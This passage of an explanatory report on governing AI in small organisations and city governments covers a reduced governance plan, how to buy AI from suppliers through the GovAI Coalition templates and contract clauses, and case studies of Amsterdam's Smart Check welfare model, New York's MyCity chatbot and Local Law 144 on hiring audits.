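The inventory takes the most time. If each of the 20 staff spends 15 minutes listing the AI tools they use, and the manager spends two hours combining the answers, the inventory takes seven hours. The other five parts take another nine hours, for a total of 16, less than half the time a full pass takes.

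**The named person** is the operations manager. She needs the director's authority to refuse a tool.

**The inventory** will be accurate only if staff can answer without fear of punishment. In this charity it lists a writing assistant in the office software, a program that transcribes meetings, a scheduling agent, a feature in the donor database that drafts appeals, and free chatbots that four people use on their own phones. Staff would not have mentioned the database feature if the manager had asked only about chatbots.

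**The data list** can start from San José's default rule of keeping anything unsuitable for public release out of prompts. The charity's list names case notes, contact details, health and immigration information, bank details and passwords. Deleting the client's name doesn't make a case note safe, because a note about a mother of four who lost her home in a particular fire could identify her to anyone who lives nearby.

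This rule also forbids the most useful task, summarising long case notes. The manager can make an exception for one tool whose contract protects the data, and record it in the inventory.

**Human review** covers letters to clients, case summaries, and any ranking of who gets help first. The reviewer has to compare the output with the original notes, because a fluent summary can leave out a court date without looking wrong. If the tool saves 20 minutes on a summary and a proper check takes 12, the charity gains eight minutes. The International Rescue Committee, a far larger charity that Wong and colleagues describe, has an explicit policy that AI supports its caseworkers and doesn't replace their judgement.

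**Permissions** matter because an AI agent can act on a user's behalf, such as by sending an email or changing a booking. Palm Desert, California, approved a policy in October 2026 that covers this. The city grades AI by its capabilities, access and potential impact, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Palm Desert City Council to Consider Adopting AI Policy for City Work* (2026). Staff need approval if a system reads sensitive information, communicates or acts without a human's prior consent, or commits the city legally or financially. Higher-risk uses need approval from both a department director and the city manager, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Palm Desert City Council Approves New AI Policy for City Employees* (2026).

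The charity can turn these triggers into software settings. Its scheduling agent can see the calendar but not the case files or the bank account. It can draft an email to a client, but a person has to send it. These limits work better in software than in a handbook, because an agent without access to case files can't leak them, whatever instructions it receives. The drawback is that staff must approve many harmless messages, and they may start clicking "send" without reading.

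Staff can report errors on a shared form with four questions: which tool was involved, what happened, whether the error reached a client, and what the person did about it. The charity should also ask for near misses, such as a wrong date that a caseworker caught. Three such reports about one tool in a month would be a good reason to suspend it. San José's 24-hour limit suits errors that reach a client, because a tenant given the wrong hearing date may have only a few days to put it right.

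Larger organisations need more than these six parts. *AI in City Hall* (2026), by Jones Walker, a law firm that advises local governments, lists the minimum for a local agency. Like the reduced version, the list includes approved platforms, owners and data restrictions, but it adds record-keeping, duties for suppliers, and evidence that the controls work. Record-keeping matters most to public bodies, because their prompts and chat histories may count as public records. For the charity, the bigger omission is evidence that its controls work. Without it, the charity has almost nothing under Measure.

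The charity could fill part of that gap with a small test. A caseworker compares 20 summaries from the approved tool with the full notes, which takes 15 minutes each, or five hours in all. If she finds a serious mistake, the charity knows right away that the tool can make them. If she finds none, the charity can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above roughly 14%, because a tool with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of producing 20 clean summaries in a row. To lower that limit to about 5%, she would have to check some 60 summaries without finding a mistake, which would take 15 hours, almost as long as setting up the whole reduced version.

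## What can a buyer demand from an AI supplier?

Most organisations that don't build AI get it from a supplier, and they have the most influence over a system before they sign the contract. They usually can't inspect or retrain the model, and after signing they depend on what the contract obliges the supplier to do. Some government contracts run for a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so a city that forgets to ask about something before signing may face the consequences for years.

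*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) examines how such purchases work in practice. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly from IT and innovation departments. All seven cities already used AI from suppliers, and five couldn't build their own. The researchers found interviewees through personal contacts, and ten of the 19 worked for cities of more than 500,000 people, so smaller towns probably have a harder time than the study suggests. The researchers didn't interview suppliers, so the study includes only the cities' accounts of what suppliers refused.

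### How AI gets in without a review

City purchasing rules mostly treat price as a measure of risk. Below a certain amount, which varies by city, an employee can pay with a government card, without a tender or a negotiated contract. That works tolerably for office chairs, but a free chatbot can receive the same confidential case notes as an expensive one. The interviews and a companion guide, Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025), in *Procuring Public-Sector AI*, describe several ways in which AI escapes review:

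- Staff sign up for free tools or cheap subscriptions. In one city, an employee used a free transcription service that lacked proper consent for collecting data.
- Companies, foundations or universities donate a system. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".
- A city joins a contract that another government has already negotiated, known as piggybacking, and usually can't add its own AI terms.
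- A supplier adds AI features to software that the city already owns.
- A contractor uses AI to do the work the city hired it for.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found that industry sometimes introduced AI to federal agencies that hadn't gone looking for it.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities outside formal tenders. Their nineteen interviews can't establish the share, but they show that rules written only for tenders will miss much of this AI. One city sends anything that involves a supplier through central review, even a gift. Three of the seven cities had an AI review separate from the purchasing process, so they could require staff to submit free tools too. A charity that rarely issues tenders has even more need for a rule that covers AI acquired in other ways.

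### The GovAI Coalition

When San José asked companies in 2023 about privacy and their use of data, the companies were hesitant to answer, according to *Government AI Coalition*, the GovAI Coalition's page on its history. City staff found that other governments had the same trouble and proposed working together. About 50 agencies attended the first meeting, in the first week of November 2023.

Four months later, on 13 March 2024, the coalition published a set of free templates. By then it had more than 150 member agencies, according to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), and its working groups had put in hundreds of hours outside their normal jobs. Five San José employees coordinated the work. The coalition reasoned that companies would find it easier to meet one set of expectations from hundreds of agencies than a different set from each.

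The GovAI Coalition grew to over 850 agencies by August 2025, according to its slides (GovAI Coalition, 2025), and to more than 900 agencies and 3,000 individual members by spring 2026, when San José voted to turn it into an independent nonprofit. StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent nonprofit* gives two reasons: a nonprofit can receive philanthropic money and employ dedicated staff, where the coalition had relied largely on volunteers. The change would also make the coalition less dependent on one city's budget, though it would then have to keep its donors.

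These figures count the agencies that joined, which is easy, and don't show how many use the templates. The two most important templates for buying are the AI FactSheet, a questionnaire for suppliers, and the Vendor Agreement, a set of clauses to attach to a contract. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called both critical to reforming how governments buy AI, although someone who worked on AI for San José co-wrote the article.

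### Request and risk screening

A purchase starts with a description of the problem. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which advises governments on purchasing, tells buyers to check first whether AI is the right solution, and to budget for preparing data and maintaining the tool as well as the initial price.

A buyer can ask whether a product contains AI, which isn't always obvious. City of San José policy requires the finance department to ask this in its tenders. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) from Washington, DC's Office of Contracting and Procurement suggests looking for words such as "personalized" and "adaptive" in a product's marketing. It also tells agencies to ask how the supplier bills. A price per user is easy to predict but can leave the agency paying for unused accounts. If the supplier of a public chatbot charges by consumption, every question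 from a resident adds to the bill.

The simplest way for a supplier to refuse a buyer's demands is not to bid. In a formal tender, a supplier that answers vaguely can also lose the contract. DC awards up to 75 points for technical quality and 25 for price, so an agency that scores the answers on testing and oversight can rank a cheap product from a secretive supplier below a more expensive one. Buyers who don't ask about risks may not be told about them. One interviewee told Johnson and colleagues that the risk of false answers never came up when the city bought a chatbot.

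A buyer should screen for risk before settling on a product. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* puts an impact assessment before the purchase, a supplier review during it, and an operating plan before launch. The European Union's model clauses for public buyers come in a full version for systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems, according to the IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*.

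The supplier can't block the buyer's own screening, but other people in the city can ignore the results. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Rebecca, worked in a city where nobody could buy AI without the reviewers' approval. When a supplier told her that basic performance figures were "proprietary", she cancelled the purchase. In other cities reviewers could only advise, and purchases often went ahead even when suppliers failed to meet the city's standards.

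### Supplier disclosure

The GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* has 23 fields. They include the system's purpose, its training and test data, its accuracy and biases, and the conditions in which it works badly. Suppliers must also explain how often they update the model and whether customers can stay on the old version. The last six questions are about how the system is used in practice, such as whether a person can overrule it, how the customer can report a problem, and whether anyone independent has studied it.

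The template includes a completed example from an invented company, which shows how easily a supplier can fill in a box without informing anyone. When asked how the city can report bias or poor performance, the company says it provides a web portal with reports on transit performance. The product classifies sounds, and the company doesn't explain how to report anything. However, it does admit that it hasn't evaluated one likely source of bias, which is much more useful to a buyer than a claim to be fair.

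Many suppliers disclose little about their training data or their product's performance. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 FactSheets that suppliers had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, using a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. On training data, 22 of the 39 got the lowest score and ten got the middle one. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure. Suppliers were best at describing what their product was for.

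The researchers volunteered within the coalition and had little obvious reason to make its main tool look weak. Their sample may still understate what suppliers will tell a serious customer, because the coalition puts completed sheets in a shared registry and may make them public. Suppliers said that public-records laws could reveal their methods to competitors. They also had little incentive to write more, because a company must complete the sheet to join the coalition, but reviewers mainly check that the answers are complete.

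A private charity may be able to get more detail than a city, because public-records laws generally don't apply to it and it can sign a confidentiality agreement. For a public body, the sheet works better as a list of follow-up questions. One supplier in the study reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Before relying on that figure, the benefits office with the chatbot would need to know how many questions the supplier tried, in which languages, and who judged the answers. If the chatbot got 45 of 50 questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. With 900 of 1,000 right, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. Both ranges apply only to questions like those in the test.

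A privacy specialist in the city interviews said her department couldn't tell whether a supplier's reported accuracy was good. DC's handbook recommends comparing the tool with a person doing the same task, which gives the office a standard it already understands. The supplier can refuse to share its test data, but if it also refuses a trial on the buyer's own questions, the buyer has good reason to look elsewhere.

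### Contract terms

A supplier provides a FactSheet voluntarily unless a contract requires it. The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement requires the supplier to provide one and keep it up to date, and it includes other duties that the buyer's lawyers can adapt. The 2024 guide lists ten provisions in the agreement, while some earlier coalition slides list eleven headings.

Everett, in Washington State, has signed a contract with similar clauses. Its *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), approved on 2 July and worth $460,000 over two years, sets nine requirements for AI features under headings that closely match the coalition's. The last column of the table gives the main weakness in each requirement.

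| Clause | What Govstream must do | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Give the city the means to monitor accuracy, including false alarms and misses | No minimum accuracy |
| Algorithmic bias | Provide evidence that it manages bias effectively for the intended use | What counts as "effectively" |
| Human oversight | Let a person check and override any output | Whether staff have time to check |
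| Explainability | Explain how the feature reaches its outputs, including its training data sources | What happens if another company trained the model and won't reveal its sources |
| Notice | Tell people in writing that AI is in use | It applies only if the city requires it |
| Process compliance | Obey laws on access to data and on appeals | It adds no new right of appeal |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check the system regularly and promptly report breaches of these rules | Govstream checks itself, with no deadline in days |
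| Training | Make suitable training available to city staff | The list of topics is optional |
| Auditing | Open relevant records and staff to the city's auditors at no extra cost, and keep records for at least seven years | The city must find someone able to do the audit |

Incident response, which the coalition's guide lists among its ten provisions, isn't among these nine.

The Council on Criminal Justice (2026) recommends that suppliers certify that they won't train models on an agency's data without explicit written consent, and that the agency keep the right to audit how they handle data. An article in the National Law Review advises customers to require that their data and prompts not appear in another client's results, and to agree on how to update the contract when the supplier makes a major change to the model. For a charity that holds case notes, the ban on training probably matters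 more than all nine clauses in the table.

Buyers can also ask for indemnity, a promise to cover the buyer's losses in certain cases. One city official described negotiating over whether the supplier would pay if someone sued the city for bias. The contract should also cover support. Another city had trouble reaching its supplier and then learned that its contract allowed five phone calls.

Some suppliers refuse buyers' demands. According to Johnson and colleagues, three interviewees had met suppliers that wouldn't let them opt out of having their data used for training, and three had asked for accuracy figures broken down by group, such as race or sex, without getting them. Two couldn't find out whether the training data contained copyrighted material. Suppliers often refused to give cities the model itself or its training data, usually on grounds of intellectual property.

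A supplier can reasonably refuse some demands. The Open Contracting Partnership warns in its *Contract clauses* guidance that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or sink them, and that even the strictest contract can't remove all risk. No supplier can honestly promise that a chatbot will never give a wrong answer, but it can accept an agreed error rate on a fixed set of questions, a deadline for repairs, and the customer's right to leave if it misses both. A buyer short of time should settle those points before negotiating the wording on explainability.

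### Monitoring, renewal and exit

City employees reported that suppliers often provided no performance results once a system was running. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked, but the supplier neither shared results nor explained how to test it, so city staff made their own measures. Four of the 19 interviewees described evaluating systems themselves, and seven thought the supplier should do it. Suppliers know the product better, but they have little reason to publish poor results. The buyer should probably run the tests itself, under a contract that guarantees access to logs and error reports.

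A buyer should repeat its test whenever the supplier changes the model. In the FactSheet's invented example, a customer who doesn't want the yearly update has to stop using the product. The benefits office can't prevent such an update, but if it has kept its original questions and the correct answers, it can find out within a day whether the new version does worse. It can also ask for advance notice, but the supplier may reply that it changes the model for all its customers at once.

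Renewal is the best time to put AI terms into an old contract, because the supplier again risks losing the customer. Until then, the buyer may have no way to object. Two interviewees said suppliers wouldn't let their cities opt out of new AI features, and six described trouble switching off features built into software they needed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI note-taker. A city can give up a meeting tool much more easily than its email or payroll system.

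Buyers therefore need to plan for leaving a supplier before they sign a contract. DC's handbook tells agencies to require a transition plan so that they can change suppliers without serious disruption. The plan should specify the format and deadline for returning the buyer's records, and how the supplier will delete its copies. Three interviewees had dealt with suppliers that refused to hand over data on city staff or residents.

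### Have suppliers changed their terms?

There is little evidence that the coalition's templates have changed suppliers' contracts. Everett's contract shows that one company accepted demanding AI clauses in 2026, but not what that company had offered earlier customers or whether a larger one would have signed. The two interview studies don't compare a supplier's contracts before and after the coalition published its templates. Many of the city interviews took place before publication or within three months after it, which was too early to judge the effect.

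Buyers have adopted the templates more visibly. DC's handbook includes a FactSheet template and an addendum of AI requirements, and several of the cities in the interview study planned to use the coalition's wording selectively. But the coalition has struggled to get answers from suppliers. It aimed for 200 FactSheets by March 2025 but had just over 50 that August.

Individual suppliers have sometimes been helpful. A drone company told one city where its autonomous system was inaccurate, and the city kept the drones out of those settings. Neither needed a new contract to do this. Buyers and suppliers gave similar accounts to Kuehnert and colleagues, including one agency that said a supplier had answered frankly, if imperfectly, because the supplier didn't fear a "gotcha". Kuehnert and colleagues advise treating the sheet as the start of a conversation and adding trials, independent audits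 and other customers' experience. This is sensible, but it favours buyers with the staff to hold that conversation.

### Small buyers and resold models

A large city, like a small charity, has to accept the supplier's standard terms when a purchase falls below the city's price threshold. A small buyer can still choose a version of the product whose standard terms rule out training on customers' data, or join a contract that a larger body has negotiated. A buyer that joins an existing contract can't add terms, as the cities found, but a good one is often better than anything a small organisation could get alone. The coalition keeps a hub of shareable contracts for public agencies. Charities and universities can join the coalition and attend its meetings, but only government agencies can vote.

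Even a large buyer may ask questions its supplier can't answer, because many suppliers build their product on a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and can't see how its developer trained it. In the FactSheet study, such suppliers often said they couldn't answer questions about training data even if they wanted to. One suggestion from the interviews was to include standard answers for the common models in the FactSheet, because "everyone is using GPT".

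A buyer can demand that a reseller disclose which model and version it uses, what instructions it has added, what customer data it sends to the developer, and how the finished product did on the task it is sold for. The reseller knows these things and should answer in full. It doesn't know about the model's training and general safeguards. The buyer usually has no contract with the developer, so for those it has to rely on what the developer publishes.

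Staff can also use a general-purpose model for tasks well outside the purpose the buyer checked. Eslami and colleagues warn that suppliers often don't restrict how customers use such models. If an office buys an assistant to answer questions about building permits, and a caseworker asks it whether a tenant can appeal an eviction, she may get a fluent answer of a kind neither the reseller nor the office has tested.

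## Do these rules prevent harm?

An organisation can have an AI policy, an inventory and a well-drafted contract and still run a system that hurts people. The clearest test of whether such controls help would be to compare similar organisations with and without them, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this for cities, universities or charities. The comparison would be hard to do well, because an organisation that checks its systems finds more errors than one that doesn't, and so could look worse. Most of the evidence comes from Amsterdam and New York, where journalists, researchers and public auditors have looked closely at particular systems and laws.

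### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a system called Smart Check to flag welfare applications with serious errors or signs of fraud. Until then, caseworkers had decided which applications to send to the city's investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people at home without notice. An investigation can delay money that a household needs, and more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing, according to the city's figures. The city hoped that Smart Check would flag fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

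The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model so they could check the city's claims about bias themselves.

Amsterdam took almost every precaution that guides on responsible AI recommend. It chose a model whose scores people can trace back to individual factors. The model used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and past benefit claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can indicate ethnicity. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

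The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, objected to the algorithm. The city dropped some variables in response, but in March 2022 the council asked it to end the experiment altogether, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city also had to decide what counted as fair. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions, and some contradict each other. Amsterdam chose to spread needless investigations evenly, so if the model wrongly flagged one in ten men, it should wrongly flag about one in ten women too. The city then tested its caseworkers for bias as well as the model, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system.

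| What the city tested | Whom it wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, May 2022 | Men and people without Dutch nationality, especially those with a non-Western one |
| Adjusted model, before the pilot | Neither Dutch nor other nationals |
| Adjusted model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch nationals and women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. To correct this, the data scientists gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had made significant errors, and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. The adjusted model passed the city's test on nationality and in internal tests was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

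In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check while a person reviewed the same applications. The model was meant to flag fewer people but flagged more, and it was no better than a caseworker at choosing the right ones. The bias also returned, in the opposite direction. The project manager wanted about another year of testing, but the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

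The model had therefore passed its tests before the pilot, then failed within months on live cases. One possible reason is that it was trained on 3,400 past investigations of people the city had already chosen to investigate, and then had to assess ordinary applicants. The pilot was also small. If 3% of its applications were fraudulent, it included about 48 fraud cases, though Smart Check also looked for serious errors, which are probably more common.

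Even thorough testing misses problems that nobody thinks to measure. Lighthouse found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, and the city said it had not looked at whether applicants had any.

It's hard to say how much harm the pilot prevented. The city went back to caseworkers, who were biased in the same direction as the failed model, and by 2025 it had postponed its promised report on that bias several times. The clearest gain is that Amsterdam didn't adopt a tool that sent more people to investigators without finding more of the right cases.

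### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to advise business owners on local rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform and was part of MyCity, a project to simplify access to city services. The city had few standards for its own AI at the time, according to council member Jennifer Gutiérrez. She said in a New York City Council statement (2025) that agencies were "left to guess their way through AI". Gutiérrez was promoting her own legislation, so she had reason to overstate the problem, but the chatbot's record supports her.

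Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in 2024. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC’s Troubled Chatbot* reports that the chatbot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips. Both practices are illegal in the city.

The city left the chatbot online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes a recorded panel discussion with Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services. He referred to an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds, and said this "can't happen to government". On the same recording, a partner at Nuvalence, which worked on the tool, said Kim's team always asked "How do we get to yes?" and didn't treat concerns as a reason to slow down. Julia Stoyanovich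 of New York University called the decision to keep the chatbot running "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

The city moved to end the project only after a change of mayor and a budget gap, nearly two years after the reporters exposed its errors. In late January 2026, Zohran Mamdani, who had taken office that month, used the chatbot as an example of his predecessor's waste while explaining a $12 billion shortfall. He called it "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000 and that the new administration hadn't yet set a date for taking it down.

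The New York City Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, found similar problems in the wider project. Its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* describes poor project management and contract oversight. The city had spent $100 million on MyCity, and its technology office had requested another $81 million.

A simple test before launch would probably have caught the chatbot's worst answers. A city lawyer could have listed questions on which the law is clear, such as whether a landlord may refuse a voucher, and checked how the chatbot answered them. A rule like San José's on retiring systems that no longer help would also have forced someone to justify keeping the chatbot, though an official as keen on a project as Kim was might have asked for an exception. Nobody seems to have counted how many landlords or employers followed the bad advice.

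### New York's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 has applied to employers in New York City, including city agencies, since July 2023. It covers software that scores or sorts job applicants or candidates for promotion and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

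For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though the employer may face a claim under other laws.

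For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for published audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers verified audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Most of the 391 employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

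These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. The city counts a tool as covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

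The published audits are also less informative than they look. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study suggested that one reason was that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two results are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all the missing people belonged to a single group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing people resembled the others, the figure was 28%. At least one auditor tested a tool on randomly generated scores, which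 contain no information about real applicants.

Complete data would not have solved everything, because an average can hide bias. *Applied and Filtered (2026)*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A check like the one New York requires would cover only these overall figures. But the shortlisting ratio was only 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time ones, and pay gaps persisted in 15 of 20 sectors. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the law, since a New York auditor would examine the step that the tool performs, not the whole process from registration to hiring. Even so, a tool's average across all jobs could hide the same gaps.

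The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the city department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential ones. They also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

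Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. They write for a firm that conducts these bias audits, and DLA Piper advises employers on the law, so both firms would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and refused to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. A department that waits for complaints will probably see little evidence of non-compliance, particularly when most calls don't reach it. Its approach may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from another law firm, describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and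 staff, a new research division, and an early focus on algorithmic decisions.

The law has changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some avoided the tools even without enforcement. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly the recruiters who replaced the tools treat them, and no law requires an audit of the recruiters. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced or increased hiring discrimination.

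### Public registers

An algorithm register should let outsiders see a risky system before it does harm. Amsterdam entered Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register before the pilot. The city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could judge better than a member of staff which applications deserved investigation. The pilot contradicted both claims. The city also wrote that it would decide only after the pilot whether the new method was better, but a resident who read the entry would still have got too favourable a picture of the system.

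The register doesn't seem to have influenced the decision to stop. Amsterdam's councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and the journalists obtained the model through a public records request. In their account, the city ended Smart Check because of its own measurements.

Registers are probably incomplete wherever a city relies on its departments to fill them in. A state audit found that New York City depends on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report on such tools, in March 2026, listed a record number. That could mean better reporting or more use of AI by agencies. San José's register, as described earlier, left out ChatGPT even though staff had accounts.

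Local Law 144 offers some evidence on who reads such disclosures, though it has no register and employers publish audits on their own websites. Trained students often found nothing after clicking through an average of 17 pages for notices and 19 for audits. None of the reports they found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and noticed employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. They recommend a central public collection that keeps past versions.

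The most useful readers of published documents may be other investigators. The enforcing department found the 32 companies it checked in publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, and the Comptroller's staff then reviewed the same companies. Publication helped in that case because researchers spent months collecting the documents and a public auditor then checked them. A small city's public register may be useful even if no resident ever responds to it, provided that a local newspaper, university or auditor eventually examines it.

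### The GUARD Act

New York City has tried to close some of these gaps in its own use of AI. In November 2025, the city council unanimously passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act, at least its third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The first bill creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' AI tools before they go into use, investigate complaints and require corrections. The second sets citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy and independent evaluation. The third requires the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed, according to the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025).

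As written, this addresses the main failure in the MyCity case, because someone outside the agency would assess a chatbot before launch and residents would have somewhere to complain. It's unclear whether the office is operating yet. The bill-tracking page *NYC Council Introduction 199* (intro.nyc, 2024) lists the first bill as awaiting the mayor's signature, but that is probably out of date, because a New York City bill becomes law if the mayor neither signs nor vetoes it within 30 days. Gutiérrez had said that the city's annual reporting on algorithmic tools would move to the new office, but in August 2026 the city's technology office was still responsible for it.

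A law can also lose its safeguards before they take effect, as New York State's LOADinG Act of 2024 did. It began as a bill on transparency and accountability in the government's use of automated decisions. Legislators later added job protections for public employees, then repealed the accountability rules and extended the job protections to cities, counties and public universities. This history comes from *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical paper by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants governments to use more AI.

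### Should local governments use such systems at all?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that local governments should avoid using such systems for critical decisions about people. Amnesty International and many campaigners for welfare recipients hold a similar view. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam on its AI systems, told the city that it couldn't engineer fairness into Smart Check. Removing the bias against migrants overall might still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He also doubted that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do.

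Defenders of such systems point out that people are biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why AI should meet a higher standard than the caseworkers, whose bias Amsterdam had made no systematic attempt to correct. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw it as a scientific trial that the city could end if it failed. The Manhattan Institute adds that refusing AI can slow claims and increase spending. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

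Smart Check is the defenders' best case, because the controls exposed a bad system before the city used it widely. But those controls took four years, about half a million euros, a team of data scientists and an official willing to stop. The Participation Council had already concluded in 2022, without a pilot, that the city shouldn't use the system, arguing that it would be disproportionate and might discriminate. Its members couldn't have known that the model would be no more accurate than caseworkers, and one failed model doesn't prove that every such model will fail. But Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that he had changed his mind and now opposes any use of AI to judge welfare applicants.

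The MyCity chatbot gave advice and made no decisions about anyone, so the case supports the opponents less than it might seem to. It mostly shows what happens when a city launches a system without adequate testing. But it also weakens the defenders' assumption that a city will act once it knows about a fault, because New York knew for nearly two years.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the weakest evidence for defenders of these rules. After two years of a mandatory control, the city still couldn't say which employers were complying, let alone whether hiring had become fairer. But the law tests only one kind of control, in which employers decide whether the rule applies to them and then report on themselves. Amsterdam compared its model with its own staff on the same applications, which is much more demanding.

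An organisation that wants to cite Amsterdam as a precedent would need to run the system alongside its staff on real cases, measure the errors of both, and give someone the authority to end the project, as Amsterdam did. A small charity or town hall usually can't do the first two, so it should follow AI Now's advice and avoid using such systems for decisions that could cause someone to lose their income or home.

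The choice of task also matters. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. Such a system could also be biased and would miss some people who needed help. But its wrong picks would lead to unnecessary letters, whereas a person whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could face an investigation and a delayed payment.

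## How can an organisation without AI specialists keep up with what AI can do?

Situational awareness requires an organisation to find out which AI tools people use in and around it, follow what AI can now do, and use that knowledge to make decisions. An organisation can do one of these tasks well and fail at another. For example, New York City knew for nearly two years that its MyCity chatbot gave illegal advice, but nobody decided to switch it off.

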